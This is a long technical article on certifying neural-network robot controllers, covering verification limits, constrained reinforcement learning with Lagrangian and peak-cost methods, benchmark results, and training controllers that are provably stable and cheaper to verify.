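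Legged robots are an intermediate case. A walking policy can be small enough for the verifiers, but the robot's body is harder to handle. A four-legged robot with three motors per leg has 12 joint angles and 6 numbers for the position and orientation of its trunk. Each of these 18 values also has a speed, so the robot has 36 state variables, three times as many as the quadrotor. The equations of motion also change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, which loosens the reachable sets further.

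For the cart, "a person is closer than 1.3 m" is a condition on one number, d. If a network receives camera images instead, the engineer would have to describe the set of all images that show a person closer than 1.3 m. Faster computers cannot solve this problem, because nobody can write down that description.

Researchers get around this by putting a second network, which generates images from a few numbers, in front of the controller. One set of questions at VNN-COMP uses this method for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for variations in the surroundings. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 questions. But the results hold only for images that the generator can produce, so a proof does not cover wet taxiways if the generator cannot produce images of them.

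### Writing the property, and the model behind it

Even without cameras, someone has to put the requirement into a form that the verifier accepts, which can take more expert time than the proof itself. The spacecraft's speed limit contains square roots, which Marabou cannot process. In the companion paper, the team replaced each root with the largest of a set of linear expressions, based on 400 directions around a circle. This introduces an error of only about 0.003 per cent, but an expert had to derive the replacement and show that it errs on the safe side. The team also replaced the round docking zone with a square that fits inside it. An attempt to simplify the problem with polar coordinates failed because the equations of motion became too complicated.

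The property that a verifier can check may also differ from the one people care about. Verifying the 71 regions proved that within 12 steps, either the spacecraft's distance to the target or its speed will have fallen, with both measured in a simplified way. This guarantees that the craft will move towards the target at some point, but not that it will arrive. The team needed a second property to prove arrival, which it left to future work.

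File formats have been another obstacle. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express conditions with non-linear formulas, so some contributors built the formulas into the network itself. Version 2.0 fixes this, and contributors provided files in the new version for every set of questions in the main track. The closed-loop competition still describes its properties in plain text, where mistakes are easy to make. Its report gives an aircraft climb rate of 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound, and presumably meant feet per minute. If a developer copied that number into the model, a verifier could still produce a valid proof, but it would not apply to the real aircraft.

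A proof holds only for the model that the verifier received, and a small change in assumptions can change the result. In the competition's pendulum task, three tools proved that the controller brings the pendulum into the required range in time, but the fourth, immrax, found a violation with the same network and pendulum. Both results are correct because the three tools assumed that the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, as the task prescribes, while immrax assumed continuous updates. The task also sets friction to zero and gravity to 1 instead of 9.8, so neither result applies directly to a real pendulum.

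Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the robot's computer rounds after every operation. A network that barely meets a limit in the proof may therefore violate it in practice. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so an engineer can allow for them with a small margin.

Errors in the physical model can be much larger. Suppose a verifier has proved that the cart always keeps d ≥ v²/4 + 0.3, given brakes that deliver 2 m/s². On a dusty floor they deliver only 1.5 m/s², so a cart that brakes from 2 m/s needs 1.33 m to stop instead of 1 m. The extra 33 cm exceed the 30 cm margin, and the cart hits the person even though the proof contains no mistake.

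## What does constraint-aware learning guarantee?

Unlike testing and proof, which start from a finished network, constraint-aware learning builds the safety limit into training so that the network is more likely to respect it. The conclusions a certifier can draw depend mainly on the kind of limit, and the kind that researchers study most would allow the warehouse cart to bump into two people a day.

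### A price or a limit

Suppose the cart can learn two driving styles, hurried and careful. Per mission, hurried driving earns 0.056 more points but causes an average of 0.05 contacts with people. Careful driving causes none. The maker has set a limit of 0.01 contacts per mission.

If the designer uses a penalty, each contact subtracts w points from the score. Hurrying then gives a higher score than driving carefully when 0.05w is less than 0.056, which means when w is below 1.12. The best policy always hurries below that weight, causing five times the permitted number of contacts, and always drives carefully above it. A cart that hurried on one mission in five would meet the limit exactly and earn more before penalties than the careful one, but no weight reliably leads to that policy.

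Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for a small textbook problem, minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. Every fixed weight drives the solution to one end of the range. Even where a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. In a classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. The researchers tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit it for 15 of 20 step sizes. It reached 84 per cent accuracy, against 74 per cent for the closest fixed weight, which overshot the target. The researchers concede that a finer search might well have found a working weight, and the task did not involve robots. But Corsi (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reviews similar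 findings for agents that act. The agents tended to ignore small penalties and learned only poor policies under large ones, and the balance became harder to find with each added requirement.

### How the multiplier works

The standard model for training with a limit is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward and a cost for each step, a discount factor γ and a limit b. If J(θ) is the expected total reward of a policy with weights θ, and C(θ) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] is its expected total cost, the task is to

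maximise J(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ b.

For the cart, the cost is 1 at any step with a contact and 0 otherwise, and b is 0.01. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a contact 100 steps into a mission counts as 0.37 of a contact, so a cart can meet the discounted limit and still touch more people than the same limit would allow without discounting. The examples below omit the discount.

The Lagrangian method solves this task with ordinary reinforcement learning and a penalty whose weight changes. It works with the function

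L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ(C(θ) − b),

where λ is a multiplier that cannot be negative. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. If the policy keeps the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves just the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the constrained task.

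Training alternates between the two players. With λ held fixed, the policy learns from the reward minus λ times the cost. The algorithm then measures the cost and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − b)).

Suppose the multiplier is 1.0, the step size is 5 and the cart has caused 0.05 contacts per mission. The new multiplier is 1.0 + 5 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 1.2, so the penalty for each contact is now 1.2 points.

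In the two-style example, this update never settles. At 1.2 the cart drives carefully, the measured number of contacts drops to zero, and the multiplier falls by 0.05 per round to 1.15 and then 1.10. That is below 1.12, so the cart hurries again and the multiplier jumps to 1.30. From then on, one round in five is hurried. The average over all rounds is exactly 0.01 contacts, but no round has that value. If the maker freezes the network after a hurried round, the customer gets a cart that makes five times the permitted contacts.

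Real networks change more gradually, but they do oscillate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the oscillation to the update rule, which adds up past violations and therefore reacts late and overshoots. An older remedy, the PID Lagrangian method, also responds to the current violation and how fast it is changing. The paper's method also estimates the disturbance that each policy change causes, and starts with a lenient limit that tightens gradually. In simulated tasks, it reduced the rate of violations by up to 74 per cent, their size by up to 89 per cent and average safety penalties by up to 67 per cent.

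The main alternative is constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. From data on the current policy, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the weights would affect reward and cost. It then takes the step that promises the most reward, provided that the estimated cost stays within the limit and the new policy stays close to the old one. If the current policy already breaks the limit, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost. The method comes with a bound on the cost after each update:

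C ≤ b + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

Here δ is the permitted distance between the old and new policies, and ε is the most that the new choice of action changes the expected future cost in any state. With typical values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ε is about 1,400. Even if ε is only 0.001 contacts, the guarantee allows 1.4 contacts above the limit, so it is almost useless for a cart with a limit of 0.01.

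### The zero-duality-gap theorem

The Lagrangian method has its own theorem. In the game above, the opponent chooses the multiplier after seeing the policy, but the algorithm in effect lets the policy respond to the multiplier. The order can change the result, and the difference between the two results is called the duality gap. If there is a gap, the best multiplier may lead to the wrong policy.

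Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that there is no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limit (Slater's condition). The proof uses the fact that any two policies can be mixed into a third, which visits each state and takes each action with a weighted average of their frequencies. Its reward and cost are therefore weighted averages too. The cart that hurries on one mission in five mixes two policies in this way.

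The theorem covers policies that can assign any probabilities to the actions in each state, and a neural network only approximates these. For networks that can come within ε of every such policy, the same paper bounds the loss by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ). With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, a multiplier of about 1.1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 2 points, while the two driving styles differ by only 0.056. Paternain and colleagues also concede that the networks in common use may not qualify, because they generally output only the mean of a bell curve and sometimes its width. Such a network can't choose at random between passing a pallet on the left and passing it on the right.

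The proof that the algorithm converges also assumes that reinforcement learning comes close to the best possible policy for every value of the multiplier. Nobody can check this for a large network. Even if the assumption holds, the result concerns the value of the best policy and doesn't certify the policy that the maker froze.

The theorem also implies that, in the ideal setting, varying a penalty weight gives the same trade-offs as varying the limit in a constraint. The advantage of the constraint is practical. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), a companion paper, calls the relation between weight and limit "not trivial" and notes that stating a limit is often much simpler than choosing a weight.

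### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | Formula | What it would mean for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| On average | E[c₀ + c₁ + …] ≤ b | At most 0.01 contacts per mission, averaged over missions |
| With high probability | P(contact during the mission) ≤ p | At least 99 per cent of missions free of contact |
| On the worst moment | largest cₜ in a run ≤ b | Never more than 5 cm inside the safe distance during a mission |
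| In every state | sₜ in the safe set, for every t and every permitted start | d ≥ v²/4 + 0.3 at every instant |

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) calls the average limit the most widely adopted in the field. Its popularity makes sense because costs add up over time as rewards do, so the usual algorithms can estimate them and the zero-duality-gap theorem applies.

It is the least useful of the four to a certifier. A limit of 0.01 contacts per mission allows two contacts a day at 200 missions a day. If the cart runs 24 hours a day, that is one contact every 12 hours, about 83,000 times the hardware failure rate that performance level d allows.

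Tightening the limit does not solve this. To match level d, the maker would have to set the limit at one contact in about 8 million missions. If each training round covers 10,000 missions, a cart ten times worse than that would still complete 99 rounds in 100 without a contact, so there would be almost no data for adjusting the multiplier. The difficulty of measuring rare failures therefore affects training as well as making testing expensive.

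An average also doesn't show how violations are distributed, as with the York delivery vehicle's time in unsafe zones. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods for networks that adapt from experience without changing their weights. On a simulated four-legged robot, one method exceeded its cost budget in 18 per cent of runs and the other in 36 per cent. Both had the same average excess, about 2.2, because the first method's violations were twice as large. A certifier would want to know how often a robot exceeds its budget and by how much, as well as the average.

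A limit that holds with high probability on each mission is somewhat better than a limit on the average. For contacts, a limit on the average already implies such a limit. If missions average 0.01 contacts, at most 1 per cent of them can have any, because each of those has at least one. An average limit on time guarantees much less. If missions average 20 timesteps in an unsafe zone, up to half of them could still spend 40 or more there. Paternain and colleagues trained a simulated agent to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability, and it learned to take the longer way round. But 99 per cent per mission is weak for a machine that works all day. With a 1 per cent chance of contact on each mission, the cart would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one contact over 200 independent missions.

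The Machinery Regulation's rule on movement space and the cart's safe-distance requirement both amount to a limit that must hold in every state. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) point out in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that policies from Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimisation generally come with no formal guarantee of meeting such a limit, even if they do well in experiments. To get one, developers have to train the policy against provable bounds or correct its actions in operation.

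### Limiting the worst moment

A worst-moment limit applies to the largest cost instead of the sum of the costs. Suppose the cost is how many centimetres the cart intrudes into the safe distance. A mission with 100 intrusions of 1 cm has a higher total than one with a single intrusion of 20 cm, but the second is more likely to hurt someone.

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that the zero-duality-gap theorem can fail for such limits. In its example, a robot repeatedly chooses between a safe action, which earns 4 points and ends the run, and a risky one, which earns 8 points, has a cost of 0.5 and lets the run continue. The limit on the peak cost is 0.4 and γ is 0.9. Among policies that choose independently at each step, the best takes the risky action with 80 per cent probability and earns 25.7 points. The Lagrangian calculation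 gives 64.8, so a multiplier may not find the right policy.

The example also shows a weakness in the limit itself. The risky action has a cost of 0.5, above the limit of 0.4, yet the best permitted policy takes it in 80 per cent of runs, because the algorithm estimates the peak by averaging over what might happen next, and 80 per cent of 0.5 is 0.4. The estimate equals the true peak only if neither the robot nor its surroundings behave randomly. A certifier who reads "peak cost" in a safety case should therefore ask whether it means the peak of every run or an average of peaks.

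Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use no multiplier. In each round, their algorithm compares the excess over the limit with the shortfall in reward divided by a large number β, and reduces whichever is larger. They prove that the best solution to this substitute problem exceeds the limit by at most ε if β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε). To allow for errors in the simulator, the algorithm also plans for the worst case within a range of similar models.

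The experiments used two simulated robots and varied gravity at random to imitate a mismatch between simulator and reality. One robot was a cart that balances a pole and is supposed to stay within 1 unit of the centre. The standard deviation of gravity was 0.5 in training and 2.0 in the test. The new method had a peak cost of zero in the test, while a Lagrangian baseline trained without the variation broke the cost limit. But the limit of 2 was lenient. Outside the safe region, the cost is the distance from the centre, so the cart could have gone twice as far as it was supposed to without breaking the limit. The experiments also set β to 25. If the discount factor was the common 0.99, the theorem would allow the cost to exceed the limit by 4, so it hardly explains the good result.

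The other robot, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, was supposed to keep the torque at every joint below 0.5, with a tolerance of 0.1. All the methods stayed within this limit during training. When gravity varied in the test, the new method stayed within the limit and earned the highest reward. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the algorithm converges.

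### Rules that depend on the order of events

Some requirements change during a task. The cart might have to stay out of the loading dock until a worker opens the gate, and then make its delivery there. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Software translates the formula into an automaton, a kind of flow chart that tracks the task's progress. The policy receives the current position in the chart as an extra input, so it can learn which rule applies at each stage.

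*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) combines this with a worst-moment limit. Its algorithm, ACQL, learns to predict the future reward of each action and the smallest safety margin that will follow. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted margin stays positive. The researchers compared ACQL with a method that subtracts 1,000 points for every unsafe step and with one that ends a training run at the first violation. They trained each method five times per task and tested each trained policy in 16 runs.

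| Task | ACQL | Penalty of 1,000 | Ending the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, always avoiding a region | 100 / 95 / 85% | 0 / 15 / 9% | 4 / 3 / 4% |
| Avoid the region only until the first goal, then reach a second | 60 / 98 / 88% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 3 / 0 / 0% |
| Alternate between two goals, always avoiding the region | 63 / 83 / 78% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% |

*Share of successful runs for a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot.*

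The comparison with the penalty method is more informative, because that method succeeded in 76 to 100 per cent of runs on tasks without a forbidden region, so its failures on tasks with one were due to the safety rule. The method that ends runs early failed at most of the easier tasks too. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced ACQL's worst-moment limit with the usual limit on summed costs, its success rate on tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent, even with the best of four cost limits. Learning to predict whether anything will go wrong is apparently easier than learning to predict how much cost will accumulate.

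ACQL still has no guarantee a certifier could use. Its convergence proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and the trained robots failed in up to 40 per cent of runs. A policy for a robot arm succeeded in all 16 simulated runs before the team used it on a real arm, but 16 successes are compatible with a failure rate of 17 per cent.

A guarantee is possible for small models. In *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) require the policy to satisfy a temporal-logic rule with probability 1. They prove that if a finite model allows such a policy, an algorithm can find one whose reward is as close to the optimum as desired. There may be no best policy. For example, if a delivery cart earns points for each delivery but must eventually return to its charger, it can always earn more by making another delivery first, but it breaks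 the rule if it never returns. A best policy does exist for rules of the form "never enter this state".

### Violations in current benchmarks

CRAX, a benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, gives the broadest recent comparison. It has eight simulated tasks, such as crossing an area full of hazards or walking below a speed limit, at three difficulty levels. They trained each method ten times per setting and counted a setting as safe if the average safety cost per run was below 25.

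| Method | How it handles the cost | Safe settings, of 24 | Highest average cost | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 1,245 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 12 | 418 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Multiplier | 23 | 25.3 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with damping | 19 | 26.5 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 481 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the limit is broken | 17 | 29.0 | 8 |
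| FOCOPS | Small steps with bounded cost | 20 | 32.5 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost | 14 | 36.3 | 3 |

*The last column counts the settings in which the method earned the highest reward of all safe methods.*

Counting safe settings understates how much the multiplier helps. PPOPID exceeded the limit in five settings, but never by more than 6 per cent. When the fixed penalty failed, it exceeded the limit by at least 35 per cent, and once reached almost 17 times the limit. The comparison is a little unfair to penalties, because the weight was 1 in every task and a developer would adjust it. Constrained methods also don't always do better. PPOSauté kept the limit half as often as the fixed penalty, and it either ignored the limit or earned almost no reward, depending on the value of a single parameter.

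"Safe" is also a weaker standard here than a certifier might assume. If each unsafe moment adds one point of cost, a policy can average almost 25 of them per run and still count as safe. Multiplier methods tend to use up this budget of 25, and PPOLag's average cost on the easiest hazard course was 24.9. If costs were spread evenly around that average, about half the runs would exceed 25.

The results were worse with camera images as input. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful. On the other three, the constrained methods gave up reward without reliably staying within the limit.

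Most methods also exceed the limit during training, before they reach a safe policy. In the speed-limit task, three of the four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked did so, although all four met the limit at the end. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the budget itself. Exceeding the limit is harmless in a simulator, but it rules out a method for a cart that learns among people.

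Some policies are still unsafe when training ends. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that a Lagrangian method for a simulated quadrotor had a violation rate of 35 per cent at the best point in training and 59 per cent in the final network. On a pendulum, the final rate was 43 per cent with a standard deviation of 49, which suggests that some training runs almost always stayed within the limit and others hardly ever did. The choice of which network to freeze therefore needs its own safety evidence.

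### Is a constraint worth the trouble?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that constraints make changes to a safety requirement visible, which should appeal to certifiers. If a developer raises a limit from 0.01 to 0.02, an assessor can see the change and object, whereas lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. Constraints add little computation, about 5 per cent per training run in one of their examples and under 2 per cent in another. A penalty can require far more if the developer has to retrain to find the right weight. In a task that required half of a network's weights to be zero, the search for a penalty weight took seven runs, while a constrained method can reach the target in one.

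The case for constraints is weaker when the requirement is that something must never happen. A large enough penalty can then be sufficient, as with the two-style cart, which has no contacts at any penalty above 1.12. Zeitler and colleagues cite a more general theorem that, in a finite model where some policy is certain to stay safe, a suitably altered reward leads to the best safe policy. Constraints are most useful for hitting a target between "never" and "always", which is seldom what a certifier wants from a safety function. However, the 1,000-point penalty in the comparison with ACQL did not produce safe robots, so the theorem gives only limited assurance to someone training a network.

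One objection to constrained training is that it is less stable. Ramirez and colleagues accept this and recommend damping the multiplier, which gives the developer more settings to tune. They reply that a penalised problem is just as noisy and only moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. This seems right, but a fixed weight does not oscillate, and a developer who has found a good one may reasonably keep it.

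Constraints can also greatly reduce performance. On the hardest block-pushing task in CRAX, PPOLag scored 5.8 points, compared with 49.5 for PPO without any limit. The limit explains only part of that loss, since FOCOPS also met it and scored 40.8. Ordinary training settings matter too. On the easiest version of the task, changing one setting unrelated to safety raised PPOLag's reward from 25 to 81. Tightening the cost limit from 25 to 15 generally reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it.

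Sometimes no useful policy can meet the limit. The hardest walking task for a six-legged robot allows only the two middle feet to touch the ground. Five of the six constrained methods kept the constraint cost below 2 and count as safe in the benchmark, but they earned almost no reward, so the robot would be useless in practice.

A limit can be impossible to meet. The cart's rule requires 0.3 m of distance even at zero speed, so a worker who walks up to a parked cart and touches it breaks the rule, whatever the policy does. If this happened on 3 per cent of missions and the limit was 1 per cent, the multiplier would rise by 0.1 in every round without end, and the reward for deliveries would count for less and less. Ramirez and colleagues regard a multiplier that keeps growing as a useful warning. Here the maker would learn from it that the rule should be rewritten to apply only while the cart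 is moving.

Corsi considers it practically impossible for training alone to produce a policy that never violates its requirements, because training only approximates the best policy. He therefore uses constrained training for soft requirements, which the agent may occasionally violate, and formally verifies the finished network against hard ones, such as not driving straight into an obstacle.

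## Can training make a controller cheaper to verify?

Even if constrained training handles the soft requirements, as Corsi proposes, the hard ones still have to be proved, which takes a lot of computation. The amount depends on the network as well as the verifier. A verifier may need seconds for one network and days for another that steers the robot equally well, because its bounds are looser for the second. Training sets the weights, so it could favour networks with tight bounds.

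Researchers have tested this idea mostly on stability, the requirement that a robot settle at a target state, such as a fixed hovering point for a drone.

### What the proof has to show

The usual proof of stability relies on a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state of the robot, rather like a height above the target. It has to meet three conditions:

- V is zero at the target.
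- V is positive in every other state.
- V falls at every control step, from every state that the proof covers.

Suppose a robot's distance x from its target, in metres, becomes x² after each step. From 0.5 m it moves to 0.25 m and then to 0.06 m, but from 1.1 m it moves away to 1.21 m and then to 1.46 m. The function V(x) = x² falls at each step if x⁴ < x², which is true when x is between 0 and 1. Every start closer than 1 m is therefore in the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the robot will settle at its target.

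In practice, researchers often require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ per step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(current state).

With κ = 0.1, the proof for this robot covers only the region up to x² = 0.9, or about 0.95 m. A proof usually covers a somewhat smaller region than the true one.

Stability alone doesn't guarantee safety, since a robot could hit a person and still settle at its target. But V only decreases as the robot moves, as with the spacecraft of Mandal and colleagues, so a robot that starts in the set of states where V is below some level ρ never leaves that set. If the set contains no dangerous states, the robot stays safe.

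For most robots nobody can guess a suitable V, so researchers train it together with the controller.

### Training on counterexamples

The standard approach is the loop that Mandal and colleagues used for the spacecraft. Developers train the controller and V, then search for states where V fails to decrease. They add these counterexamples to the training data and train again, repeating the process until the search finds no more.

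A formal solver finds a violation if there is one, but it is slow. A gradient search starts from random states and moves each of them step by step towards a larger violation. It is fast but can miss violations. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses three quick searches first and then a solver, whose counterexamples also go into the training data. If a candidate controller fails the final stability check, the algorithm rejects it and returns to training.

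In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues used only quick searches during training and left the formal proof to the end. This made training fast. A controller for a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, took 8 minutes to train and another 1.1 hours to prove stable. In a harder version, where the controller had to estimate the drone's state from lidar, training took 7.5 minutes and verification took 8.9 hours.

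The imbalance arises because training corrects individual states, while the verifier computes bounds over boxes of states. The two-neuron network from the section on proof, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), never exceeds 1, but the simplest bounding method gives 2. If the limit is 1.5, a search for counterexamples finds none and training stops, but the verifier still has to split the input because its bound is above the limit.

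### Training on the verifier's own bounds

Certified training reduces the bound itself. In the example, the bound exceeds the limit by 0.5, and training would treat this excess as an error. Multiplying both terms by 0.75 lowers the bound to 1.5, so the proof succeeds without a split. The drawback is that the network's largest output also falls from 1 to 0.75, although 1 was acceptable.

This works for small sets of inputs, but a stability proof has to cover every state in which the robot may operate, and bounds over such a large set are useless at first. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore moved the splitting into training as well. Their method, CT-BaB, needs the robot's equations of motion and works as follows:

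1. The algorithm cuts the region of interest into a grid of boxes. For the planar quadrotor, the region extends 0.75 m from the hover point in each direction and includes every tilt angle and speeds up to 4 m/s. The first grid has 46,336 boxes.
2. For each box, it computes an upper bound on the violation. A state counts as a violation if V is below ρ there and the next step either fails to lower V enough or takes the drone out of the region.
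3. Training adjusts the weights of the controller and V to reduce every bound that is above zero. A small extra term penalises violations that a gradient search finds. Another term lowers V when too few random states have a value below ρ, since training could otherwise meet the conditions by shrinking the proved region to almost nothing.
4. After each pass through the data, the algorithm halves every box whose bound is still above zero.
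5. When training ends, the verifier α,β-CROWN loads the final boxes and continues splitting those that remain unproved.

In the fourth step, the algorithm tries cutting the box along each state variable and keeps the cut that leaves the smallest total error. Suppose a box has a bound of 0.3, and cutting it by position gives halves with bounds of 0.2 and 0.1. The total is still 0.3. If cutting it by speed gives 0.1 and −0.2, the total is 0.1 because negative bounds don't count, so the algorithm cuts by speed. It leaves easy parts of the region in large boxes and divides hard parts into very small ones.

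For the quadrotor, the 46,336 boxes grew to 29 million, and 95.6 per cent of those were proved by the end of training. α,β-CROWN worked through another 154 million to finish the proof. The controller is tiny, with one hidden layer of eight neurons and 74 weights, about a sixtieth as many weights as the warehouse cart's network.

### What the speed-up consists of

The quadrotor controller trained with CT-BaB took 49 seconds to verify, compared with 1.1 hours for the one from Yang and colleagues, and its region of attraction was 16 times larger. For the lidar version, verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region was 164 times larger. Three of the researchers behind CT-BaB also worked on the older method, so the baseline is probably fair.

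Both methods use the same verifier, so the gain must come from training, which produces a network that is easier to verify and supplies boxes that are already split. Shi and colleagues also timed the verifier without these boxes. Verifying the ordinary quadrotor then took 144 seconds, so the network accounts for a factor of about 27 and the boxes for another factor of 3. The lidar version did not finish within 12 hours, which is longer than the older method took, so its elevenfold speed-up depends entirely on reusing the boxes from training. The comparison slightly understates CT-BaB's advantage, because CT-BaB verified a larger region, which is harder.

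The figure of 164 also sounds larger than it is, because it compares volumes in eight dimensions, four for the drone's state and four for the error in its estimate of that state. The larger region is only about 1.9 times as wide in each dimension. It still fills only about 0.1 per cent of the region of interest, and the proof does not cover a drone that starts in the rest of that region.

An assessor can largely ignore how CT-BaB trained the network, because a faulty training run cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim. But the assessor should still confirm that the boxes in the file the verifier loads cover the whole region, because any states in a gap between boxes go unchecked.

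### A faster verifier is a different gain

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report a larger speed-up, but it comes from the verifier. On the systems they had trained, verification was 40 to 10,000 times faster with their extended version of α,β-CROWN than with dReal, an older solver that decides logical formulas about real numbers.

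| System | State variables | dReal | Extended α,β-CROWN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 10.9 hours | 3.9 s | 10,000 |
| Mass pushed along a line | 2 | 6 minutes | 3.0 s | 120 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 25 minutes | 3.6 s | 406 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 28 minutes | 3.9 s | 434 |
| Vehicle on a path, wide steering limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s | 30 |
| Vehicle on a path, narrow steering limit | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s | 39 |
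| Pole on a cart | 4 | no result | 21 hours | |

The smallest speed-up is a factor of 30, slightly below the range in the abstract. A robot maker that already uses α,β-CROWN would get none of this speed-up by changing the training method.

The contribution of training is a larger region of attraction. Li and colleagues work in continuous time, where V has to fall at every instant, and they build on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. An ordinary Lyapunov function proves that some set lies inside the region of attraction. A Zubov function W marks the exact edge of the region, because it rises from 0 at the target to 1 at the boundary. One way to construct it is to add up the robot's distance from the target over its whole future path and squash the total into the range from 0 to 1:

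W(x) = tanh(a · ∫ ‖distance at time t‖ᵖ dt).

If the robot never returns, the total is infinite and W is 1. For a robot that moves at the speed −x + x³, with a = 1 and p = 2, W(x) = x²/(2 − x²). This equals 0 at the target and reaches 1 at x = 1, and a robot that starts anywhere beyond 1 keeps moving away from the target.

For a real robot the integral has no such formula, so a network learns W in the first stage of training. The algorithm uses the current estimate of W to choose the training states, half from inside the estimated region and half from near its edge, where W is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely land in the region. For the pole on a cart, the final region fills less than 1 per cent of the training domain. The algorithm also enlarges the domain whenever a simulated run leaves it but still returns to the target. The second stage removes the remaining violations by training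 on counterexamples.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. No controller worked, even in simulation, when they replaced Zubov's function with random sampling or used counterexample training without the first stage. The first stage alone produced controllers that always balanced the pole in simulation but never passed the proof. Only the full method produced provable controllers. Training can therefore determine whether a controller is provable at all, which matters more than making the proof faster.

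Li and colleagues report a 5- to 150,000-fold gain in the size of the region. Where they completed the proof, the region was 2.3 to 330 times larger than that of the best earlier method. The 150,000 figure is for the planar quadrotor, for which they only searched for counterexamples and found none. After 58 hours, α,β-CROWN had proved only that the drone never leaves a certain set, not that it settles. For a full three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, longer searches still found violations. More than a million simulated flights from the region all converged, which is useful evidence but not a proof. By the 3/T rule, this supports a failure rate below about 3 in a million for starts drawn in the same way.

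The proofs also leave out a small hole around the target, where V is so flat that tiny violations are unavoidable. This is rarely a practical problem, because the hole occupies less than 0.1 per cent of the region and a robot that enters it stays there. Mistakes in the set-up are more worrying. Li and colleagues found that two earlier methods did not ensure that the robot could rest at its target. In one published controller for the mass on a line, the command at the target was 0.37 instead of zero. The mass would have moved away from the target, so the stability guarantee was void. An assessor can catch this error by running the network once.

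### How often training fails

Published verification times usually come from successful runs. Li and colleagues also ran each method, including an early version of CT-BaB, five times per system from different random starting weights and counted how many runs produced a controller that passed verification.

| System | Yang and colleagues | Early CT-BaB | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
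| Mass pushed along a line | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Vehicle on a path, wide steering limit | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Vehicle on a path, narrow steering limit | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pole on a cart | not tested | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Planar quadrotor | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5, without a full proof |

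On the seven systems that all three methods attempted, early CT-BaB failed in 10 of 35 runs and the older counterexample method failed in 5. With so few runs, the difference may be due to chance, and the published version of CT-BaB may be more reliable. Researchers also tend to tune competing methods less carefully than their own, though two of the people here worked on both.

Failed training runs add to the time needed to get a verified controller. In the published paper, CT-BaB trains a controller for the pole on a cart in 49 minutes and verifies it in 2.7 seconds. If only one run in five succeeded, a developer would need about four hours of training on average to get a controller that passes, and the 2.7 seconds would hardly matter. A failed run doesn't create a safety risk, because the verifier rejects the controller before anyone installs it.

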